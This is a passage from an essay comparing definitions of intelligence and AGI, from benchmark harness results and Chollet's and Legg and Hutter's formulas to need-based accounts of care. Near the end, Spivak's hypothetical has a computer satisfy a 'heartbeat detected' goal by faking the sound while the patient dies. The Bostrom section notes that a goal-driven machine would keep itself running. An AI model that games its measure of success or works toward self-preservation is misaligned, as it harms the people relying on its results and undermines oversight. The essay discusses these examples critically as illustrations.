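The set-ups differ in their "harness", the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote for itself. With the alternative, the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also preserved Astra's reasoning between requests and condensed the history when it grew too long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but a large gap remains when the settings match. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At "none", it scored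 35.2% and 96.7%, so what the harness kept seems to matter more than how much Astra reasoned before a move.

The standard harness clears the model's memory after each step and leaves it only its notes. The human testers kept their memories, so 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people. With the adapter at the highest setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The standard-harness score of 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar point about progress over time. OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

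Whether the adapter is part of Astra depends on what it contributes. The foundation published a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, and nobody would credit that score to the model. A harness from Duke University, developed on three of the public games, is a less obvious case. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left the model at 0% on yet another. The foundation concludes that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

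The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT. A reasonable rule would be to count scaffolding as part of the system if it would help with any long task, and as prior knowledge if it contains someone's ideas about the particular task being tested. The adapter would then count as part of Astra. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which makes sense if taking good notes is part of intelligence.

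Other models have since reached similar scores. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. It also listed Astra at 99.95%, so the table apparently uses scores from the adapter.

The test counts only moves, so even a perfect score leaves out two things that Chollet considered in 2019, how much computation the system uses and how much it already knows. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 for each they finished. Training on thousands of similar games would reduce the number of moves a model needs without making it better at learning anything else. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and points out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life.

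### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The quick learner in the leaf example had good examples and as much time as it needed, but an ambulance crew has to treat a patient before the test results are in, and cannot think through every possible diagnosis. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang argues that people would not have developed most of their cognitive abilities if they had always had enough knowledge and resources.

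Wang's definition provides no formula. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) explains that people can sometimes compare two things without being able to assign a number to either, and that some pairs can't be compared at all. If Anna learns languages faster than Ben, but Ben learns instruments faster, there may be no answer to who adapts better. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

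Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, replaces Wang's "insufficient" resources with "limited" ones. Every real computer has limited memory and speed, so this condition excludes no actual machine. Xu prefers it because it lets ordinary machine learning count as intelligent. *General* intelligence also requires adapting to an open environment, where new kinds of problem can appear and old regularities can fail. Limited resources will be insufficient in such an environment, so Xu's definition of general intelligence is close to Wang's. Xu doesn't specify the "principles" of intelligence that the definition refers to, which makes it less exact than it looks.

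Xu holds that a typical machine-learning system is intelligent during training but not afterwards, when it only applies what it has learned. This distinction is hard to apply to systems like Astra. Even if Astra's network stays the same throughout a game, its notes change, and it plays better because of them. Whether it adapts during play depends on whether the notes count as part of the system.

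Bennett sets a higher standard, counting a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" plans useful experiments, works out causes and decides when to stop exploring and use what it knows. An ARC-AGI-3 player does a little of this when it presses a key to see what happens. But scientists also have to decide what is worth investigating, so Bennett requires autonomy and motives.

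### Speed in place of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose giving up the word "general". One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. They argue that humans are specialists who can't see the limits of their own abilities. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standard of a modern computer. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, as well as useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

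Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that brains are general in the sense that matters, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough. Both claims can be true, since a brain that could learn anything computable in principle may still be unable to do so in a lifetime.

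Their case against generality relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others on average across every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody will ever need to solve them. Chollet concludes from the theorem only that a learner has to start with some assumptions about the world. A learner whose assumptions suit our world could still be good at a great many of its problems.

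The proposal also keeps much of the generality it is meant to replace, because "any task humans can do" is a very broad requirement. And "speed" needs a unit, such as training examples or hours. With enough chips, the slow learner might get through its 10 million leaves in an afternoon, while the quick learner waits a week for ten. The slow learner would then be faster by the clock, although Chollet's formula puts it far behind. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic limits on resources, but they don't say how to weigh training examples against hours.

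### What a system adapts to

A system can only get better at something by some standard, and in most of these definitions the standard comes from outside the system. In Chollet's formula, the task includes its own scoring rule, and he says he does not try to model why a system should pursue the goal. Xu refers to "certain metrics". Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with "utility" and leave open whether that means economic value, social agreement or something else.

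Definitions of this kind are capacity-based, with learning as the one capacity that matters. This includes ARC-AGI-3, although the foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests and mentions the player's "intrinsic drive". The designers decided what counts as winning, and the prompt tells the model that its goal is to win. Astra has to discover the goal but has no stake in it, and losing a life in the game doesn't deprive it of anything it needs.

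Bennett comes closer to defining intelligence by needs, because he holds that a body implies goals. A battery-powered robot has to find a socket whether or not its programmer thought of it. However, he treats the purpose of a system as whatever it does, which makes it hard to distinguish needs from habits. For example, if a moth circles a lamp until it dies, circling would count as its purpose.

Chollet's formula could also cover survival, with "stay alive" as the task and the number of days survived as the score. It would then measure how efficiently an animal *learns* to meet its needs. An animal that met them all by instinct would have a learning efficiency of zero, though it would do well on a need-based definition.

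The theorem prover does poorly under these definitions. If programmers supplied its method, it had the whole solution from the start and scores zero on Chollet's formula. Xu explicitly denies that brute-force search is intelligent. If the prover learned from a library of proofs, Chollet would attribute the intelligence to the system that did the learning and regard the finished prover as its product. Goldfeder and colleagues would welcome such a specialist, but they too would look for intelligence in whatever can learn the next speciality. Bennett would say that the prover lacks motives.

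Whether the crow counts as intelligent depends on how it acquired its abilities. If it learned where to find food in January and which shapes in the sky are hawks, it is intelligent by Wang's definition, which does not require human-level intelligence. Xu would probably have to call it generally intelligent too, since a wood is an open environment and a crow's brain is small. It would still fall short of Bennett's scientist, and of ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. If it hatched with all its abilities, it would not meet Wang's, Chollet's or Xu's definition, however many winters it survived.

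## Definitions that count goals achieved

A crow that hatched with all its abilities is not intelligent under the definitions based on learning, but it still finds food in winter. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence by results of this kind, as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments.

Legg and Hutter see reasoning, planning and learning from experience as means of achieving goals. They call intelligence the *effect* of such capacities and don't require any particular set, though someone who lacked one of these would cope with fewer situations. An octopus or a machine might get the same results from capacities that people don't have. The number of goals GPT-5 achieves doesn't depend on whether long-term memory is one ability or two.

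Legg and Hutter also disregard how an agent gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. They answer that they would not care about the table if such a machine could solve a huge range of problems. They also reject Wang's condition that an intelligent system must work with insufficient resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligent", although an engineer who pays for computing power might prefer the system that uses less of it.

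### From a sentence to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's model, each time an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, it may do better by noticing the bias and changing its guess. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions are worth taking.

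An agent's result in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total never exceeds 1, so they don't need a separate rule for how much to discount later rewards. A slow learner misses the early rewards and may never make up for them.

They include every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An agent's "universal intelligence" is the sum, over all environments, of:

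2^(−K) × the reward the agent can expect

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits these four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which the examiner would mark wrong.

A sensible choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each, and hands over the note if the player says yes. An intelligent player learns the pattern and says yes to the 13th note, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure on which the intelligent player does better on average, and they get it by giving simple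 environments more weight.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does seem to have a gap, because the razor is a rule about what to expect, whereas the weights determine how much each success is worth. For example, a doctor should suspect common illnesses first, but a medical exam should not give half its marks for recognising a cold.

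### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist gets half the reward everywhere. Then someone rewrites the programs in a new language, in which A takes 3 bits and C takes 1.

| Environment | Weight in old language | Weight in new language | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
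|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Specialist's score** | **0.5** | **0.125** | | |
| **Generalist's score** | **0.4375** | **0.4375** | | |

Although neither agent has changed, the specialist is more intelligent in the old language and the generalist is far more intelligent in the new one.

The specialist's win is awkward for a definition of general intelligence, even if the language stays the same. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They give it a very low score, below that of a crude agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation and acts at random one time in ten. But Deep Blue scores low partly because chess is complicated, and a specialist in something simple enough could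 outrank much broader agents.

The choice of language is a more serious problem. As with Chollet's formula, a new language changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount. But K is an exponent here, so a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter concede that a new language can change the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the languages are simple.

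In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some language gives that strategy almost the highest score any agent can get. Such a language assigns a short program to an environment that punishes every other strategy. For example, suppose a one-bit program describes an environment that gives the full reward to an agent that never acts and nothing to one that acts at once. This environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh at most 1/2. The idle agent therefore scores at least 0.5, and an agent that acts at once scores at most 0.5.

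AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, and no computer can run it. Leike and Hutter show that even AIXI can score close to 0, while other agents score close to 1, if it is designed for one language and scored in another.

Nobody would choose such a language except to make this point, and Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. It could be defined as one that is easy to translate to and from some standard language, but they note that someone then has to choose the standard. This definition also wouldn't exclude every rigged language. One of Leike and Hutter's makes AIXI stick to a fixed strategy as long as the strategy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, yet ordinary programs need at most 10 extra bits to run in it.

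Nobody can compute K in general, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's scores. Legg and Hutter reply that they have proposed a definition, not a test, and that a test could use a random sample of environments. This is a good answer to the complaint about computing K, because a property can exist before anyone can measure it. But it doesn't settle the choice of language, which is part of the definition, and the formula isn't fully specified until somebody makes that choice.

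Adding up the results also assumes that all environments can be compared on one scale, as *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out. Wang's Anna, who is quicker at languages, and Ben, who is quicker at instruments, could be ranked only after someone decided how to weigh languages against instruments. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also ties generality to the range of environments in which a system can predict and steer events. It offers no way to quantify that range and concludes that there is no mature formal theory of generality yet.

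### Where the reward comes from

In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment supplies the reward, so an examiner gives an agent a new goal by changing what the environment rewards. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent could have only one goal. They grant that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

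They admit that this arrangement is artificial for living things, whose rewards do not come directly from the universe. A burn, for example, hurts because of how the body responds to heat. A more accurate model, they write, would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They would not give the agent complete control over its own rewards, because a perfect agent would award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

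"Outside" therefore has an unusual meaning here, because the agent is only the part that makes decisions. If the crow's brain is the agent, its empty stomach belongs to the environment, as hawks do. Hunger and an examiner who hands out peanuts play the same role in the formula. An engineer could also compute a robot's reward from the state of its body. The score would be the same whether the agent was meeting its own needs or carrying out someone else's tasks, so anyone who thinks the difference matters has to add it to the definition.

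### Whether any goal will do

If the environment can reward anything, an intelligent agent can presumably pursue anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine far more intelligent than any person might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

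He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is hard to deny under that definition, since someone who can plan a wedding can also plan a bank robbery. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which defends the thesis, treats examples of highly intelligent people as a hint that intelligence did not strongly affect their ethics. These examples are only weak evidence about machines, because even very different people share most of their biology.

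Bostrom borrows a harder case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man might still be superb at planning and so highly intelligent. If the man booked an operation without anaesthetic because it fell on a Tuesday, most people would probably call him stupid as well as irrational. Bostrom's meaning departs from ordinary usage, but it suits his purpose of predicting what powerful systems would do.

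The sand-counting machine also complicates the contrast between goals and needs. It can't count if it breaks down, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom expects the same to be true of almost any goal that extends into the future. If the machine then found its own electricity and repaired its own joints, it would be meeting several needs by its own abilities, but only in order to keep counting sand.

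Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. "For me, having a goal is the essence of intelligence," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 (quoted in *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*). He complained that large language models mimic people instead of figuring out what to do. Sutton's view that intelligence requires a goal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

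Sutton's main disagreement is with people who would measure intelligence without mentioning goals. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does this by measuring the computational capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals. According to the paper, people judge this capacity informally by noticing how many different correct responses a system gives across different situations. But a response is correct only as an answer to some question or a step towards some result, so deciding which responses are correct still requires a goal.

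It is less clear what having a goal involves. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton asked whether a thermostat has a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answered that a system has a goal if it is useful for an observer to think of it that way. For example, a person playing chess against a computer does better to assume that it is trying to win than to trace its code. By this standard, a language model working through a list of software bugs also has a goal. The standard does not require the goal to be the system's *own*, as hunger is the crow's own. Sutton does not dismiss language models completely. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

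### Whether reward is enough

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which argues that all cognitive capacities can arise from the pursuit of a single reward. For example, a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, choose where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. A list of capacities might include telling crocodiles from logs, but the paper's account can also explain why an animal would have this ability, which is to avoid being eaten.

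Legg and Hutter test an agent in infinitely many environments. Silver and colleagues think a single environment is enough to produce general intelligence if it is as rich as the natural world, where an animal has to forage, fight and flee within one lifetime. They also think almost any reward would work. If an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects, it could start by picking them up on a beach. But to collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry stone and eventually set up a company.

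Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go. Although its only reward was for winning, it discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance local battles against the whole board. The same method worked for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They acknowledge that examples like these are much narrower than anything an animal faces.

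"Reward is enough" presents a theory of intelligence. Silver and colleagues define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as an ability to "flexibly achieve a variety of goals in different contexts". One could accept this definition without accepting the theory.

Bacteria are a problem for the theory. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Bacteria live in the same rich world as squirrels and multiply very successfully without planning anything. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, so they could reply that a bacterium, which can sense and do very little, faces a much simpler problem than a squirrel. But then a rich world isn't sufficient, and the agent also needs a body or tools that make thinking worthwhile.

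A critique in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and criticizes the paper for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. Silver and colleagues concede that a designer could in principle get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Their hypothesis makes the substantial claim that capacities will also appear when the reward has nothing to do with them, as with the pebbles. However, they don't guarantee how fast an agent would learn, so if an experiment failed, they could always say that the agent was too weak or its world too simple.

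Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward fails to explain knowledge, perception, language and several other abilities. He likens the idea to radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had already replied that, unlike behaviourists, they allow an agent to build and use internal states. This answers the charge of behaviourism but not the rest of the objection. Hunger explains why a squirrel would benefit from a map of its nuts, but not how its brain stores one.

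Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing every aim to a single number. Silver and colleagues think one number can represent a weighted combination of aims. A weighted sum works badly for needs, because no amount of food makes up for a lack of water. A designer could keep a single number by setting the reward to the level of whichever is in shorter supply, but the agent would then have to work out whether it was hungry or thirsty.

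An essay also called *Reward Is Not Enough* shows how a single reward can work badly for two tasks. A young songbird has to learn its song, and part of its brain judges how good each attempt sounds. The obvious choice is to give more reward for better singing. But the bird also has to decide when to practise and when to look for food, and if the same reward governs that decision, the best singers may keep practising and go hungry. Rewarding only food would be no better, because the bird couldn't learn from it which notes were flat. The example suggests that a brain needs different signals for different parts of its work, even if they all serve survival.

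### Usefulness to people

Engineers mostly want machines to achieve people's goals, and some definitions of AGI make this the standard. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, one would list the work people do, give each kind a value and check whether machines do most of it better.

"Most" is ambiguous, since it could refer to the number of occupations, the hours or the wages. The economic value of each kind of work also changes as machines improve. If a program does bookkeeping for almost nothing, the price of bookkeeping falls, and bookkeeping makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. A system could then outperform humans in one profession after another, while each profession came to count for less. Fixing the list at a particular date, such as 2018, would avoid this,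 but the charter doesn't mention one.

"Autonomous" also has a limited meaning in the charter. An accountant who works unsupervised is autonomous in one sense, even if she prepares tax returns only for the money. A machine could likewise work unsupervised for months on tasks that all came from its customers, without acting from any motivation of its own.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes intelligence from usefulness. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve ours. Bostrom's sand counter could therefore be extremely intelligent without being beneficial. Russell treats usefulness as a goal for engineers, whereas OpenAI's charter makes it part of the definition of AGI.

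Both "economically valuable" and "ours" raise the question of whose purposes count. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of AGI depends on assumptions about what some group values or which goals are worthwhile. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Such values are perhaps most explicit in OpenAI's definition. By specifying "economically valuable" work, it treats other work as less valuable, which would include unpaid care for one's own elderly father.

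Other tests measure usefulness in money or jobs. One, from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, requires a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another, from Nils Nilsson, measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Someone might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test through fraud, and many people who are good at other work, such as nursing, would fail it.

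Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard values in a definition as a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and more people to have a say in choosing them. Their argument also applies to Legg and Hutter, who describe universal intelligence as objective although somebody has to choose the language that sets its weights. The argument doesn't make intelligence merely a matter of opinion, because once people have agreed on a set of goals, whether a machine achieves them is a factual question.

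### What the prover and the crow would score

The theorem prover resembles Deep Blue. It earns rewards in environments that reward proofs and in those that happen to reward doing nothing. But it would never learn to press a button that dispensed a reward every time, so the crude agent with its table of past rewards should beat it in most languages anybody would choose.

A fairly simple addition could change this result. Suppose someone wrote software that turned each situation into a mathematical question about which action would bring the most reward, sent the question to the prover and carried out the answer. The combination might score extremely well. Legg and Hutter would attribute this intelligence to the whole system and very little to the prover alone, even though the prover does nearly all the difficult work. That is reasonable if intelligence means achieving goals, but it seems less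 reasonable if intelligence means what McCarthy called "the computational part" of that ability, the definition Sutton started from.

The crow should beat the prover too, if it can learn from food rewards. But nearly all of its score would come from tiny artificial puzzles, and very little from its actual life. Describing a whole wood, with its weather, hawks and hidden acorns, would presumably take a very long program, so the formula gives surviving there almost no weight. Even if the program were only 1,000 bits long, the weight would be about 10^(−301). A crow that hatched with all its abilities and couldn't learn might do badly in the puzzles. Legg and Hutter suspect that even people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

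They set no threshold for counting as "generally intelligent", so they give no yes-or-no verdict on the prover or the crow. Silver and colleagues would probably judge the crow more favorably, because they think some animals may have general intelligence, and an adaptable crow pursues many goals in one rich environment, much like their squirrel. Neither is an AGI by OpenAI's definition, since the prover outperforms people at only one kind of work and the crow does no paid work. In Russell's terms, the prover benefits anyone who wants a theorem proved, while the crow is good at achieving its own objectives but does little for ours.

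## The argument that intelligence serves a living thing's needs

Surviving in a wood counts for almost nothing in Legg and Hutter's formula, because a wood takes a long program to describe. Some philosophers and biologists start from survival instead. Their argument, pieced together from several writers, has five steps:

1. A living thing has to act in order to go on existing.
2. Some events are therefore good for it and others bad for it.
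3. Information about those events therefore has significance for it.
4. Intelligence is skill in dealing with this significance.
5. A system with nothing at stake therefore has no intelligence of its own.

Someone who accepts this conclusion can still consider machines useful. On this view, a pocket calculator gives the right answers, but those answers matter only to the person using it.

### Why a cell has something at stake

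The first two steps come from the philosopher Hans Jonas. His teacher Martin Heidegger had put "care" at the centre of human existence. *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* (2013) quotes Jonas's complaint that Heidegger had never, as far as Jonas knew, traced care back to the body, "to concern about nourishment, for instance".

Jonas traced a living thing's needs to metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts until something breaks it, a cell has to keep replacing its molecules or die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", and Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, identifies three features of it. The cell makes itself into an individual, with a boundary, by its own activity. It has to keep renewing itself in changing surroundings. Because it has to, some events help it continue and others don't.

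Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on the theory of life and cognition, added two conditions, precariousness and adaptivity. A process is *precarious* if it would run down without the other processes that support it, even if its physical surroundings were otherwise the same. If a cell breaks open, its molecules drift apart. *Adaptivity* is the ability to register whether conditions are getting better or worse and to respond. Thompson describes simple chemical bubbles that maintain themselves by producing their own membranes and repairing tears in them, but can't adapt.

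A bacterium swims straight ahead while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, tumbles at random when the concentration falls, and swims on once it happens to face a better direction. Thompson points out that sugar is food only for something that lives on it, since nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food. He calls the bacterium's activity "sense-making" and sums up his view as "living is sense-making in precarious conditions", though he doesn't intend this as a definition of life.

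Examples of things that are precarious but not adaptive are easy to find. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish three kinds of fragility using a glider from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. A stray cell in its path can destroy it, and the glider cannot steer around that cell.

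Some critics deny that anything can be good or bad *for* a cell. *Encounter and Otherness* discusses their charge that Jonas projected human inwardness onto nature. They argue that he knew from his own experience what hunger was like and attributed that feeling to creatures that may have no inner life. His remark that "life can be known only by life" leaves him open to this charge. The paper considers the criticism partly misguided but agrees that Jonas's account has gaps.

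On a more modest reading, sugar is good for a bacterium in the sense that it keeps the bacterium going, whether or not the bacterium feels anything. Oil is good for an engine in the same sense, but the engine does nothing to find any. The rest of the argument relies only on this reading, so it doesn't depend on whether bacteria have feelings.

### How much a piece of information matters

The third step has a mathematical version. Standard information theory measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. If a crow remembers both where it hid an acorn and the pattern of the bark beside its nest, the theory measures the two memories in the same way, even though only the first helps the crow find food.

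To separate them, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define meaningful information as the information a system needs in order to maintain its own existence. A researcher would measure it like this:

1. Choose a system, its environment and a period of time.
2. Choose a "viability function", a number for how well the system is continuing to exist.
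3. Let the system run, and record its viability at the end.
4. Run it again after scrambling the match between the system's state and its surroundings.
5. Repeat with partial scrambling, to find the least information that leaves viability as high as before.

Only the information that remains in the final step is meaningful. Suppose a bird knows which of two places has its food, which is one bit of information. It also has 1,000 bits about its surroundings that could be scrambled without affecting its survival, so only 1 of its 1,001 bits is meaningful.

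Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare a rock, a hurricane and a bird that hides food. Swapping rocks between fields would not make them more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea would be about as strong an hour later. But a bird moved to an unfamiliar forest would be more likely to die, because it couldn't find the food it had hidden. Information can also have a negative value. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would live longer if its senses were scrambled.

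The argument explains why memory should count as part of intelligence when digestion doesn't, which lists of capacities leave unexplained. Both keep the bird alive, but memory does so by carrying information about where its food is. A researcher finds the one bit of information that matters by experiment, but the measure doesn't explain how the bird itself picks out that bit, which is part of what philosophers call the frame problem.

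The researcher also chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit this, although they want a kind of meaning that doesn't depend on goals an observer has assigned. Their own function is based on entropy and gives higher values to a system that stays within a narrow range of physical states. A living human and a living rhinoceros both do so, and they concede that a system could keep its entropy low without keeping its identity. They reply that a viability function, unlike a list of goals, applies to any physical system, and that staying in existence is necessary for achieving almost any goal. This makes survival a less arbitrary standard than points in a game, but an observer still has to decide what counts as surviving.

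### A forager with a poor sense of direction

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried the measure on a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel continuously, and dies when its fuel runs out. Food appears at random places and decays if uneaten. The forager turns towards food it senses and eats any within reach. The researchers scrambled its information by adding random errors to its sense of direction, and measured its average lifetime over 10,000 runs at each of 200 levels of error.

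Suppose the forager can sense food up to 10 metres away and reach anything within 5 metres of its path. If it sets off 30° to one side of food 10 metres away, it passes 10 × sin 30° = 5 metres from the food and can just reach it. With a larger error it would miss, so it needs to know the direction only to within 30° either way. That is a 60° range, or a sixth of the circle. Narrowing a full circle down to a sixth takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

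For any reach r and sensing range R, the threshold in bits is:

log₂ (π ÷ arcsin(r/R))

A sense of direction accurate to within 1° either way would provide about 7.5 bits per sighting. The extra 4.9 bits would shorten the forager's route slightly but hardly affect its survival. In the simulations, the average lifetime stayed almost level as the errors grew, then fell steeply once the errors passed the threshold. Changing the forager's speed or search method didn't move the threshold.

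But the value of its senses also depends on how much food there is. A forager with no sense of direction still runs into food by chance, and does so more often if it moves faster. At a certain speed, it would find food as fast as it burned fuel. At half that speed, Sowinski and colleagues' formula gives it an average lifetime twice as long as its starting fuel would last, and at nine-tenths of that speed, ten times as long. Close to that speed, it can live almost indefinitely, and knowing where the food is makes almost no difference.

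A crow that a keeper looks after in an aviary is in much the same position. Scrambling its memory would hardly shorten its life, so by this measure the memory has lost nearly all its meaning, though the crow's brain hasn't changed. This is a serious problem for measuring the crow's intelligence in the same way, because moving a bird to an aviary doesn't make it stupid. One could instead measure how well it would survive in the wild, but then somebody has to decide which surroundings are the right ones.

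### Care

Several recent writers make the argument in terms of care. The mathematician David Spivak (2026) notes in *Who cares about a computation?* that the first "computers" were people, often women, who did calculations by hand. Turing's model of computation included the steps they followed but not their reasons for doing the work. One woman might have cared about the mission, another about supporting her family.

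Spivak imagines putting a computer in charge of a patient and defining success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would see that the measurement no longer reflected the patient's condition and would rush to check on the patient.

Spivak thinks evolution made care "hard to fake". Hunger keeps bothering an animal until it eats. Animals that could easily switch such signals off, or whose signals were wrong, tended to die, so bodies have become "an active record of who died and who thrived". He believes today's computers don't care about anything, but expects that somebody will invent one that does. He doesn't know how to specify what would make such a computer *want* its servers to be in good condition, rather than just keep track of whether they are.

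He may overestimate how hard these signals are to fool. Sweeteners taste like food but provide little energy, and a painkiller stops the pain of a broken tooth without mending it. A body, like the computer with the recorded heartbeat, can mistake a measurement for what it measures, though evolution has presumably removed the most dangerous mistakes.

Spivak's essay also gives only limited support to the last step of the argument. He compares intelligence to electric current and care to voltage, whose product is power. In this comparison, a machine without care has plenty of intelligence but needs someone else to drive it.

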